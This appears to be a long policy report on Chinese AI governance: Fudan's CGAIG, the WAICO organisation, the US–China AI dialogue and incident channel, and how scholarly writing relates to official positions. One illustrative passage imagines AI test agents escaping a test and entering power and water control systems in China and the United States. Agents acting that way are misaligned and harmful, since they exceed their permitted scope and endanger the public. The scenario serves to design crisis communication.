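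CGAIG presented many first-year achievements at its forum in July 2026, including an index that scores 40 economies on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Gao Qiqi, who co-signed the Science paper on extreme risks and now works at Fudan, led the work on the index. Rankings in such an index depend heavily on the weights. A country with excellent models that shares little could rank near the top or in the middle, depending on how much inclusiveness counts.

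Other Fudan units did some of the work on the list. Two institutes led the development of Mirror 2.0, an AI system that helps ethics committees review research and now covers medical uses of AI. A laboratory compiled a book on AI in the humanities. CGAIG seems to serve partly to showcase work from across the university, which is reasonable for a centre led by the university's president but makes the centre's own output harder to judge.

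### Two weeks in Shanghai

From 11 to 25 April 2026, 21 people from 12 developing countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda, attended a capacity-building course on AI in Shanghai (CGAIG, 2026). The science ministry hosted the course, the industry ministry guided it, and the China Internet Network Information Center organised it. CGAIG supported the course, and its secretary-general, Yao Xu, gave a lecture.

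The course had 18 lecturers, of whom CGAIG names 17.

| Theme | Lecturers named | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and theory | 5 | AI and the real economy, the digital economy, China's governance model |
| Applications in industry | 8 | Steel production, health care, seismic exploration, smartphones |
| Standards | 1 | China's work on AI standards |
| Safety and governance | 2 | AI in public administration, information management |
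| Development and security | 1 (Yao Xu) | How China balances the two |

Nearly half of these lecturers spoke about applications, which is probably what most participants wanted. A health ministry with too few doctors has more use for a diagnostic tool than for a lecture on superintelligence. But nobody seems to have taught the participants how to test a model before a government office relies on it, a practical skill for any country that buys AI from abroad.

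Five of the 17 came from companies, including ByteDance and the phone maker OPPO, and two of these worked in international business or global commercial operations. The participants also visited Ant Group and an industrial supplier. They therefore learned about AI partly from people whose job is to sell it, though learning how companies use AI requires talking to companies.

CGAIG does not say who paid for the course. It was part of a science ministry scheme of technical training for developing countries, so the ministry probably covered most of the cost.

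Fudan's summer school for the BRICS countries (including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) is less generous. Tuition in 2025 was 12,900 yuan, or about $1,776, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Fudan University Shanghai Summer School (BRICS Program)* (2025). The Fudan Development Institute's *Shanghai Summer School (BRICS Program) 2026* lists scholarships and self-financed places for a three-week course, with a 10% discount for students nominated by partner institutions. All students pay for their own flights, visas and meals. The air fare alone could be a serious obstacle for a student from Ethiopia, which is also a BRICS member.

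Gu (2025) reports in *The 2025 Shanghai Summer School (BRICS Program) was successfully held* that the school received 400 applications for 35 places. Ten places went to Brazilians, six to Russians and two to Indians.

AI is only a small part of the summer school. CGAIG's *Exploring AI Governance, Shaping the BRICS Future* (2026) describes only two AI activities, a day at the World AI Conference and an afternoon at a China–BRICS AI centre, where students tried smart glasses and a system for paying with their palms. These visits may interest students in Chinese technology, but they would not prepare anyone to regulate it.

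China plans to train far more people. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) mentions 5,000 places in AI training for developing countries, which officials offered at the July 2026 conference. At 21 people per course, that would take about 238 courses like the one in April. Online teaching would be cheaper, but participants would make fewer contacts.

### The network launched in Geneva

On 5 July 2026, AI centres from several continents launched a network at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva. Zong (2026) reports in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* that the network includes nearly 30 centres and organisations in 19 countries. Institutions from 12 countries and the African Union signed the cooperation framework at the ceremony. The network responds to the UN's call for voluntary ways to build AI capacity and has UN support.

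The network works through a "contribution list", where each member states what it can provide, such as data, teachers or computing time, and can request what others offer. For example, a centre in Nairobi that needs help with a crop disease model could find a centre in India offering staff who have built one, without going through two foreign ministries. The list works only if members offer things that others need, and the poorest centres may have little to offer in return.

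Zong reports that CGAIG led the core preparatory work, which included planning the interim secretariat and drafting the operating rules, and made proposals on the cooperation framework and priority projects. This preparatory work could matter more than any single course, because a secretariat usually sets the agenda and sees every request, and later members rarely reopen questions settled by an organisation's first rules.

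CGAIG's role looks smaller because other people must have started the work, and because institutions from Senegal, India and elsewhere developed the network with it. The preparations took nearly two years, and CGAIG was less than a year old at the launch. Zong wrote for a Shanghai news outlet and Fudan republished the article, so neither had much reason to describe the Indian and Senegalese institutions' work in detail.

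### From the 2023 initiative to WAICO

CGAIG is a small part of a larger Chinese programme. Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, in October 2023. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a thirteen-point road map covering subjects such as AI safety and infrastructure. On the same occasion, Li proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), intended as a permanent body through which governments can do some of the work in the plan.

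Fudan also reviews this programme. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) uses the action plan as a baseline and tracks AI policy worldwide over the following year. CGAIG says the report includes "comprehensive cases" of China promoting inclusive AI. Yao is secretary-general of a centre that opened at the conference where Li announced the plan, so the report is better evidence of what China has done than of how well those efforts worked.

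Twenty-nine countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti's list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia and South Africa. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported eight more signatories on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. The latest count is 38, reported by the Russian site Klerk.ru on 26 November.

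These 38 countries have signed the agreement, but probably far fewer are fully bound by it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month, the broadcaster Vesti reported.

WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is therefore not a UN agency, and the UN cannot direct it. Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026).

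### Does it complement the UN?

Xue Lan told the People's Daily that it was "a complete misconception" to think WAICO might replace the UN in certain areas. In the interview, which Pekingnology translated, he argued that the UN's 193 members give it legitimacy, but that many issues also need concrete action, which WAICO would supply.

António Guterres gave this view some support in Shanghai, where he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But a UN Secretary-General speaking at a host's opening ceremony was unlikely to call WAICO a rival. He also said that a handful of countries could not govern AI.

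Xue's later article makes his claim harder to accept. In October he wanted the UN to concentrate on core functions such as capacity building. A month later, Xinhua quoted a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. The UN and WAICO would then be doing the same job. Duplication is not necessarily harmful when so many countries want training, but a ministry with three AI specialists can't send them to every meeting, and China has more influence at meetings in Shanghai than at those in Geneva.

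### The case that it builds a bloc

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 calls WAICO one of China's parallel institutions. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, he argues that WAICO can spread China's approach without replacing existing forums. In his view, it can train officials and convene governments until that approach, including state control of information, seems normal to them, and members can then promote it at the UN.

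Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, partly agrees. She thinks WAICO may serve China by "building a standing constituency for its UN positions", but that so far it seems mostly to bring together projects China was already running with individual countries.

The membership fits the idea of a bloc fairly well, since none of the 37 signatories named by RIA Novosti and Yicai belongs to the G7 or the European Union. But Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya have their own interests and don't simply follow China, and joining WAICO doesn't stop them from working with the United States.

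UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has also invited the United States to join. It describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips. Beijing risked little by making the offer, because nobody expected the Trump administration to accept it.

The Geneva network looks much less like a bloc. Its signatories include institutions from Germany and India, and neither country is among the 37. Fudan put a lot of work into a network it has to share with these institutions, which suggests that China does not want only loyal partners.

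### The case that it builds a market

The Star's *China prepares to unseat US in fight for AI market* (2025) suggests that more favourable rules could help Chinese companies sell hardware and services abroad. Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University expects WAICO to give China a "first-mover advantage" in emerging AI markets, according to Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*. He also warns of more friction with Pax Silica.

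Xue does not really dispute this. He told the People's Daily that Chinese companies could build infrastructure in developing countries and find "valuable growth opportunities" there, and that ways of using AI invented abroad could improve how China uses it. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has also courted foreign business. In October 2026 he welcomed support for WAICO from the Tsinghua business school's advisory board, which Tim Cook chairs, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

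Help with a commercial motive can still be useful. Companies that want customers in Ethiopia have a reason to support Amharic, and an Ethiopian visitor to the 2026 conference named Amharic support as an attraction of Chinese AI. But a government that trains its staff on one country's systems may become dependent on them, because changing suppliers could be expensive, and its officials may adopt that country's standards without deciding to. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread this way, through infrastructure and models more than through documents.

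Open-weight models reduce that risk. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3, just before the 2026 conference. It ranked in the top three on one index, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). A ministry that runs such a model on its own computers can keep using it even if relations with Beijing worsen. But such models may bring China more users than revenue, which is also the weakness of Di Dongsheng's export plan. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model whose weights are free.

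### Results in recipient countries

There is very little evidence of results so far. WAICO can't have produced many, since the foreign ministry was still talking in November about getting it into operation. CGAIG reports that several participants in the April course saw it as a starting point and wanted more cooperation with Chinese institutions. People tend to say such things to their hosts after a free trip, and the participants can't yet know whether the course was useful.

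There is slightly more evidence of activity from the Geneva network. Joseph Wafula, who directs an AI centre at a Kenyan university, told CGAIG's July 2026 forum that Kenya was among the first places to use the contribution list. He gave no example of a completed project, though the network was then less than two weeks old.

Other speakers at the forum described needs that a short course can't meet. Chuor Porchourng of the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology named infrastructure shortages, cultural bias in training data and the difficulty of producing good local content. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who runs an AI laboratory at a Senegalese university, wanted developing countries to become better negotiators. CGAIG doesn't list negotiation among the April course's subjects, and it would be awkward for a ministry to teach it to people it would later negotiate with.

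Fudan could find out more at modest cost by asking the April participants after a year whether they had built anything, changed a rule or trained colleagues. The approximately 365 applicants the summer school turned away in 2025 could serve as a rough comparison group for its students. The admitted students were presumably stronger to begin with, so a simple comparison would overstate the school's effect, but it would still be more informative than remarks at a closing ceremony.

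## The institutes and the official US–China talks, 2024 to 2026

China and the United States held one official meeting on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. When their presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume talks, scholars at Tsinghua, Peking University and Fudan already had proposals. The governments have since announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which several of these scholars had asked for, but have published almost nothing about how it will work.

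### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 with two American officials, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists other participants from bodies such as China's science, industry and planning ministries, its internet regulator and the US Commerce Department, but none from either country's defence ministry. China used part of the meeting to protest against American restrictions on its AI industry.

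No second meeting followed that year, although Biden and Xi issued their statement on nuclear weapons in November. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, both governments said they would keep cooperating on AI. Sun Chenghao of CISS took this as a sign that both American parties see a need to talk to China, but it was a weak sign, since no talks followed for months.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted the dialogue to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, the newsletter aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

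They took about four months. In September, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in Taiwan's United Daily News, reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the discussion and counts it as the first round of the new dialogue.

The talks' new leadership could put CISS at a disadvantage. The foreign ministry chaired the talks for China in 2024, but in 2026 they became attached to the trade negotiations. In October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokeswoman when the dialogue would meet and who would attend. She suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. CISS's founding chair was a vice foreign minister, so its best contacts are presumably in the foreign ministry, which no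 longer runs the talks.

After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced on 25 September a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, published the next day, refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

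The difference is mostly stylistic, but it could matter in an emergency. An official who took the American term literally might not report a fault in an ordinary hospital system. The Tsinghua and Brookings teams had compiled their glossaries to prevent this kind of confusion.

### The missing November meeting

The two texts also differed slightly on timing. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. United Daily News then reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date.

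No public report appears to confirm that this meeting took place or who attended. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a caption that still described the exchange as due that month. In early December, the Free Press Journal called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The governments may have met quietly or postponed the round.

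Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, but the presidents' conversation was not a working session on how to test models.

### Qi Haotian's channel for checking an anomaly

CISS published a collection by Xiao and colleagues a month after the Beijing summit to offer ideas for the resumed talks. Some of the ideas predate the agreement, since Xiao Qian wrote her essay before Trump arrived in Beijing.

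The most detailed proposal is by Qi Haotian of Peking University. He starts from the US–Soviet hotlines but wants a channel with a much narrower task. Officials would use it to "verify whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not to end a crisis or decide who was to blame.

Qi does not define these words, but their meaning is fairly clear. A real anomaly is one that has happened, not a false alarm from a broken sensor. A local anomaly affects a single place or system, while a spreading one reaches others. A degraded system still runs, but badly. A spoofed anomaly is one for which somebody has faked the evidence, perhaps to make the other country look responsible.

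The two governments would agree beforehand on a short template. Qi suggests five items:

- when the anomaly happened;
- which sector it affected;
- how confident the sender is about who or what caused it;
- any signs of spoofing;
- what the sender has done to stop it spreading.

A government could fill this in quickly without handing over code or naming the exact systems affected. The item on confidence is particularly useful because it lets officials admit they don't yet know the cause without seeming to hide something.

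This hypothetical case shows how the channel might work. An American AI company is testing how well its agents find software faults. Some of the agents escape from the test and enter the control system of a power company in eastern China.

| Hour | What happens | What the governments tell each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Substations switch off. Engineers trace the commands to rented servers in Virginia. | Nothing yet |
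| 1 | Engineers rule out a broken sensor and disconnect two control rooms. | Beijing: electricity, within the past hour; low confidence about the cause; stolen passwords, so the American address may be a disguise; two control rooms isolated |
| 3 | US officials find out who rents the servers. | Washington: an AI company's test agents are probably responsible; moderate confidence; no signs of spoofing |
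| 5 | The company finds the same agents in an American water utility. | Washington: the anomaly is spreading, and the company will shut the agents down at hour 6 |
| 6 | The company shuts them down, and the commands in China stop. | Beijing: the commands have stopped |
| 8 | Power returns. | Both: final times and containment steps; diplomats will deal with blame and compensation |

Washington's message at hour 5 is the most valuable because Chinese engineers can check it by seeing whether the commands stop an hour later. But if the commands do stop, that shows only that somebody in the United States could stop the agents, which would also be true of a deliberate attack. The infection of an American water utility makes it more likely that the incident was an accident, though Beijing might have only Washington's word that the utility was infected.

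The case also assumes that American officials can identify the operator within three hours. With a delay like OpenAI's after the Hugging Face attack, Washington could only have reported low confidence for days, while pressure grew on officials in Beijing to respond.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests a partial remedy in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first require large domestic AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then agree on when to notify each other. Gong Ke, the engineer who spoke at the Hong Kong forum, similarly wants the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents must be reported. These rules would have to come with better monitoring, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

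### Dong Ting's few hours

Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, wants to give governments more time in another kind of crisis, one caused by disinformation. She observes that disinformation has barely come up in US–China talks on AI, and that elsewhere governments mostly mention it to accuse each other. Anyone can now make a convincing fake video in minutes, but forensic experts need days or weeks to check it. By then, governments may already have protested and the public may be furious.

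Her main proposal is to give the two governments a few hours to consult and check before either responds politically to a major incident involving AI-generated content. They would add this arrangement to their existing crisis channels. For example, if a video appeared to show a Chinese ship firing on an American one, Washington would ask Beijing what it knew before accusing it of an attack.

Dong's model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy had taken almost twelve hours to receive and decode. Both ideas give leaders more time before a decision they can't take back, though the comparison is slightly awkward because the hotline sped up messages, while Dong mainly wants to slow reactions.

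A few hours are not enough for a forensic check, by Dong's own figures. The consultation would work best when a government could quickly produce other evidence, such as the ship's position. It would be much less useful if the video was genuine and the responsible government denied it. Leaders would also have to explain their silence to an angry public, which Dong herself considers politically almost impossible.

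She also suggests that labels showing the origin of AI-generated images should be readable in both countries. These would help people trace content made with tools that add the labels, but a forger could choose a tool that doesn't. Finally, she proposes that governments publish more official records in machine-readable form, so that language models have better sources on US–China relations. This would help with treaties and dates, but less with disputes in which the official records contradict each other.

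### Sun Chenghao's two extensions

Sun proposes building on the 2024 principle that humans should control nuclear weapons. China and the United States would first encourage other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt it, and promote it at the UN. They could also extend it to other strategic weapons with a strong deterrent effect.

He leaves the choice of weapons to Track II talks, and it would be difficult. Long-range conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyber weapons could all qualify. Human control would be fairly easy to define for launching a single missile, but much harder for a cyber operation that makes thousands of small decisions after it starts.

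Sun also wants specialists to divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and look for AI risks at each one. This would address Qi's concern that AI affects many parts of a nuclear force besides the final order. But Sun advises against rushing into detailed military talks, because secrecy and distrust make them unlikely to succeed. He sees more room for discussing unemployment, disaster forecasting and other civilian subjects.

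In May he recommended discussing chip exports in separate meetings, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This is sensible advice for both governments, since China had raised American restrictions in Geneva and disputes over chips could otherwise take up the time meant for safety.

### Xiao Qian's agenda

Xiao published her article on 3 September, three weeks before the Washington summit. She divides the possible agenda into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects on society. Besides the contact points and limits on cyber activity described earlier, she proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. Its members could compare how each country tests models before release, classifies risks and reports incidents.

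She suggests that discussion of effects on society start with employment, education and the protection of children. These are probably the easiest subjects to agree on. Discussing them could keep the dialogue going when relations are poor, but it wouldn't help officials who had to decide overnight whether a power failure was an attack.

Xiao's most useful observation is that an "expertise-authority gap" separates companies, universities and specialist groups, which have much of the knowledge about frontier AI, from governments, which have the authority to manage a crisis. A diplomat at a contact point might receive Qi's template within an hour and then need a day to find somebody who understood it. Xiao therefore wants better links between officials and experts, and venues where Chinese and American scientists can meet without endangering their future travel or their employers. The problem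 is real, although her own institute would benefit from such meetings.

She criticises both governments. In her view, Washington undermines its interest in shared risks by adding sanctions and export controls. Beijing calls for technical discussion but had not published a clear agenda for the dialogue, so many of the proposed topics came from the United States. She is much franker here than in her article for CGTN.

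In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan set out conditions for cooperation, which aisafetychina summarises. She supported exchanging methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but said China would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using safety as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. Her conditions would make the technical working group harder to run, because its members would have to agree on whose tests to use.

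### American objections

VOA reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead. Comparing safety tests could give away some of that lead, since a good test of hacking ability contains knowledge about hacking. Even Qi's short template might show a rival which sectors a country monitors closely and how quickly it notices an intrusion. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They could reduce the risk by exchanging general methods and keeping the test questions secret, though each would learn less.

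Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the talks can achieve much more. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. He still sees some value in dialogue to help each government understand the risks and build confidence.

Kyle Chan of Brookings is more hopeful. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he says that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for Trump to approve discussions, though Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely. If Chan is right, Chinese progress could make the talks more necessary but harder for an American president to defend.

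Bessent argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks is for American companies to stay ahead. On that view, chip restrictions may do more for safety than meetings. A government can restrict chips and still answer an emergency call, but new restrictions can worsen the atmosphere for technical talks. Xiao had asked both countries to avoid new restrictions right before a dialogue. On 16 November, eleven days before the reported date of the next round, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

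### What the governments adopted

In the table, "adopted" means both governments have announced the idea, even if they have not carried it out. "Absent" means neither has announced it, though officials may have discussed it privately.

| Proposal | What the governments have announced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents (Qi, Xiao) | Both agreed to create one | Adopted |
| A narrow task and a data template (Qi) | No published definition of an incident or list of data | Absent |
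| A few hours to consult about suspected fakes (Dong) | Nothing | Absent |
| The nuclear principle for other nuclear powers (Sun) | No joint effort | Absent |
| Human control of other strategic weapons (Sun) | A broader military understanding, according to Bessent | Partly adopted |
| Comparing tests before release (Xiao) | Bessent expected an exchange | Partly adopted |
| Early work on misuse by non-state actors (Xiao) | Bessent named it as an aim; the joint mandate mentions only risks and benefits | Partly adopted |
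| A regular technical working group (Xiao) | Nothing | Absent |

The military understanding is the hardest to classify. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That covers far more than nuclear weapons, and in some ways goes further than Sun's proposal. The Chinese account describes a much weaker commitment. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

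Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Americans have not explained whether a person would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Vladimir Putin, who was also in Shenzhen, said the three leaders broadly agreed on paying attention to AI's security risks, which falls well short of a Russian promise on nuclear weapons.

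None of the matches proves that the scholars influenced the agreement. The incident channel was an obvious idea given the precedent of the Cold War hotline, and the attack on Hugging Face in July gave both governments another reason to want it. Bessent concentrated on the channel in his preparatory meetings with Chinese officials, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 28 September, a foreign reporter told China's foreign ministry that the arrangement seemed to reflect American thinking more than Chinese. The spokesman responded by restating China's support for the UN, as Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports. Xiao's complaint that Beijing had left much of the agenda to Washington also suggests that the Americans contributed more.

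Ideas may have passed from officials to scholars too. CISS says it does commissioned research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, so its researchers could have known what officials were considering before writing their proposals. They also made so many that some would probably have matched almost any agreement on AI.

The governments adopted the general ideas but, as far as anyone can tell, not the distinctive ones. If they later publish rules for the channel under which callers rate their confidence in the cause and list signs of spoofing, the overlap would be much less likely to be a coincidence.

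## Whether academic writing predicts official positions

Diplomats and analysts abroad read Chinese scholars partly to predict what Beijing will do next. The overlap between the scholars' proposals and the 2026 agreements with Washington suggests that their writing can predict policy, at least for broad ideas. On AI, academic writing has predicted fairly well which risks Chinese leaders would come to mention, but it has been a poor guide to what they would require of companies. Earlier official documents often predicted later ones better than academic writing did.

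### Four models of what scholars do

*Why do Chinese IR scholars matter?* (Feng and He, 2019) discusses four models of the role of international relations (IR) scholars in Chinese policy. Each model implies a different pattern in what scholars and officials publish.

| Model | What happens | What a reader should find |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Experts who share a view of a problem persuade officials | Scholars settle on an idea first, and officials later adopt it, details included |
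| Free market | Scholars argue, and officials take what they like | Open disagreement, with most proposals leading nowhere |
| Policy signalling | Scholars reveal or test a position that officials are considering | Several well-connected authors take up a new line at once, shortly before an official move |
| Mirroring policy | Scholars explain decisions already made | The official text comes first, and articles repeat its wording |

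Persuasion and signalling are hard to tell apart because in both cases the article appears before the policy. A forecaster can use the article in either case, but anyone claiming that the scholar changed the policy has to rule out signalling.

An article that repeats existing policy doesn't help predict it, but it can help foreigners understand what leaders mean. MERICS's *Decoding Chinese concepts for the global order* notes that official terms are often too vague for outsiders to grasp their implications. Three days after Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference, Yao Xu of Fudan's CGAIG appeared in a CCTV News programme about it, *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), which took its title from the speech.

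Mokry (2025) argues in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* that experts shape policy, repeat official narratives and explain China's positions abroad. The same scholar can do all three at different times, so it makes more sense to classify a text than its author.

### How analysts weigh a text

Analysts usually begin with the posts an author holds. In her doctoral thesis, *The construction of China's national interest*, Mokry (2023) judges how close experts are to the state by their formal ties, seats on advisory groups, state research grants, awards and contact with leaders. An online appendix to *Reconceptualizing International Order* lists such connections for four Chinese theorists, including Yan Xuetong, the founder of the World Peace Forum, where the idea for the Tsinghua–Brookings talks came up.

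How close an institute is to the state depends on which part of the state is meant. SIIS is closer to government than any of the university institutes, but Mokry classes it as distant from the state because it answers to the Shanghai government and has only limited ties to the central leadership.

Good connections also matter less when leaders don't want advice. According to Mokry, the party sought more work from think tanks from 2015, but signalled less interest in university scholars after 2016, when Xi tightened political control over campuses. I-AIIG and CISS are think tanks inside a university, so it is unclear which trend affected them more.

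An editor at the People's Daily has more to lose from publishing an article that leaders dislike than an editor at China-US Focus does, so an article in the People's Daily is better evidence that leaders find a view acceptable. However, leaders may accept many views that they never adopt as official positions.

Timing offers some evidence of a link between academic writing and official positions, but it is easy to overinterpret. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the People's Daily described AI safety as a shared challenge for the two countries. According to aisafetychina, scholars at CISS, Fudan and a state research institute published on AI cooperation between 11 and 14 May. The presidents then agreed to start a dialogue. Officials may have encouraged some of these articles. But editors want articles about a summit in the week it takes place, and Fu Ying had already called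 in Munich that February for cooperation on catastrophic risks.

Official formulas, the set phrases that leaders repeat, have become less informative. Mokry found that references to party concepts in state funding calls rose steeply after 2018, and that scholars who wanted prestigious grants had to align their work with those concepts. When nearly everyone has a reason to use a phrase, readers can infer little from it about what the author knows, and they can learn more from sentences that no formula required.

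The last check is to compare the Chinese and English versions. *'Translators and traitors'*, a guide from the University of Technology Sydney, warns that the foreign ministry's translations vary in quality, often paraphrase, and sometimes differ from the Chinese because they address different readers. According to CSIS's *Translation matters*, the choice of one translation critically affected the conclusions of a 2020 State Department paper about China.

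An English reader could easily find a false match between academic writing and Xi's 2026 speech. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi 2026), the official English text, Xi asked how to meet ethical challenges "through adaptive governance". This sounds like Xue Lan's agile governance, but "adaptive" and "agile" could translate the same Chinese term or different ones. The title of the speech itself begins "Joining Hands" in the official version and "Working Together" in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi 2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism. Xi also used the phrase "adaptive governance" in a question, so it didn't commit him to a particular way of regulating.

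### Xue Lan for two audiences

Xue's interview with the People's Daily in July 2026 was quite different from his answers on Capitol Hill three months earlier. In Washington, he admitted weaknesses in China's regulation and wanted China and the United States to work together on safety standards. In the interview, which Pekingnology translated, he said no other country was as proactive as China in guiding AI, praised Xi's "vision and foresight", and saw "little reason to expect more" from the United States for now.

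A reader might have predicted cooperation with the United States from the Washington transcript alone, or a focus on China's own organisation, WAICO, from the interview alone. Both predictions would have been partly right, because China agreed to an AI dialogue with Washington and kept recruiting members for WAICO.

Xue told both audiences that AI is developing unpredictably, that governance lags behind it, and that poorer countries should benefit. He probably holds these views firmly, but they were already common in official speeches, so they are of little use for forecasting official positions.

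Xue also told the newspaper that humanity "must retain ultimate control" over AI. Xi had said nearly the same thing a few days before, so Xue appears to have been repeating the official position, although he had supported human control for years. His remark that people must avoid a stage in which AI improves itself without human engineers is more informative, because no official formula required it. If a Chinese regulation later restricts self-improving AI, the interview will count as an early sign of that policy.

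### What one article is worth

An article helps a forecaster only if such articles appear more often before a position becomes official than they do otherwise. Suppose that scholars are discussing 100 possible positions, and 20 of them will become official. An ordinary journal carries an article in favour of 60% of the positions that become official and 30% of those that don't. A more selective outlet does so for 30% and 5%. (All these numbers are invented.)

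| Outlet | Positions with an article that become official | Positions with an article that don't | Chance after seeing an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 12 in 36, or 33% |
| Selective | 6 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 6 in 10, or 60% |

Without any article as evidence, the chance that a position will become official is 20%. An article in the ordinary journal raises it to 33%. An article in the selective outlet raises it to 60% because that outlet very rarely publishes articles about positions that fail, although it also publishes fewer than the ordinary journal about positions that succeed.

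When the selective outlet publishes no article on a position, the position's chance of success falls only slightly, from 20% to about 16%, because the outlet publishes nothing on 14 of the 20 successful positions.

A second article in the ordinary journal would raise the chance from 33% to 50% if its author had reached the same view independently. But Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting, for example, all work at CISS, so three articles by them may provide little more evidence than one.

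### Mokry's test of the wider record

Nobody seems to have measured these rates for Chinese writing on AI. Mokry's thesis is the closest substitute, though it covers foreign policy in general, mostly from 2013 to 2019. She compared about 100 official statements with more than 500 think-tank reports and about 2,000 journal articles. For each change in the official line, she checked whether an expert had written about it first, then read the passage to see whether it made the same point.

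In March 2019, for example, Premier Li Keqiang described a world of growing uncertainty. Mokry counted a journal article that had already called rising uncertainty the main feature of international politics. She excluded another that mentioned it only in a footnote about an Australian government paper. That exclusion was sensible, but even the article she counted is weak evidence of influence, because Li could easily have seen the uncertainty for himself during the trade war.

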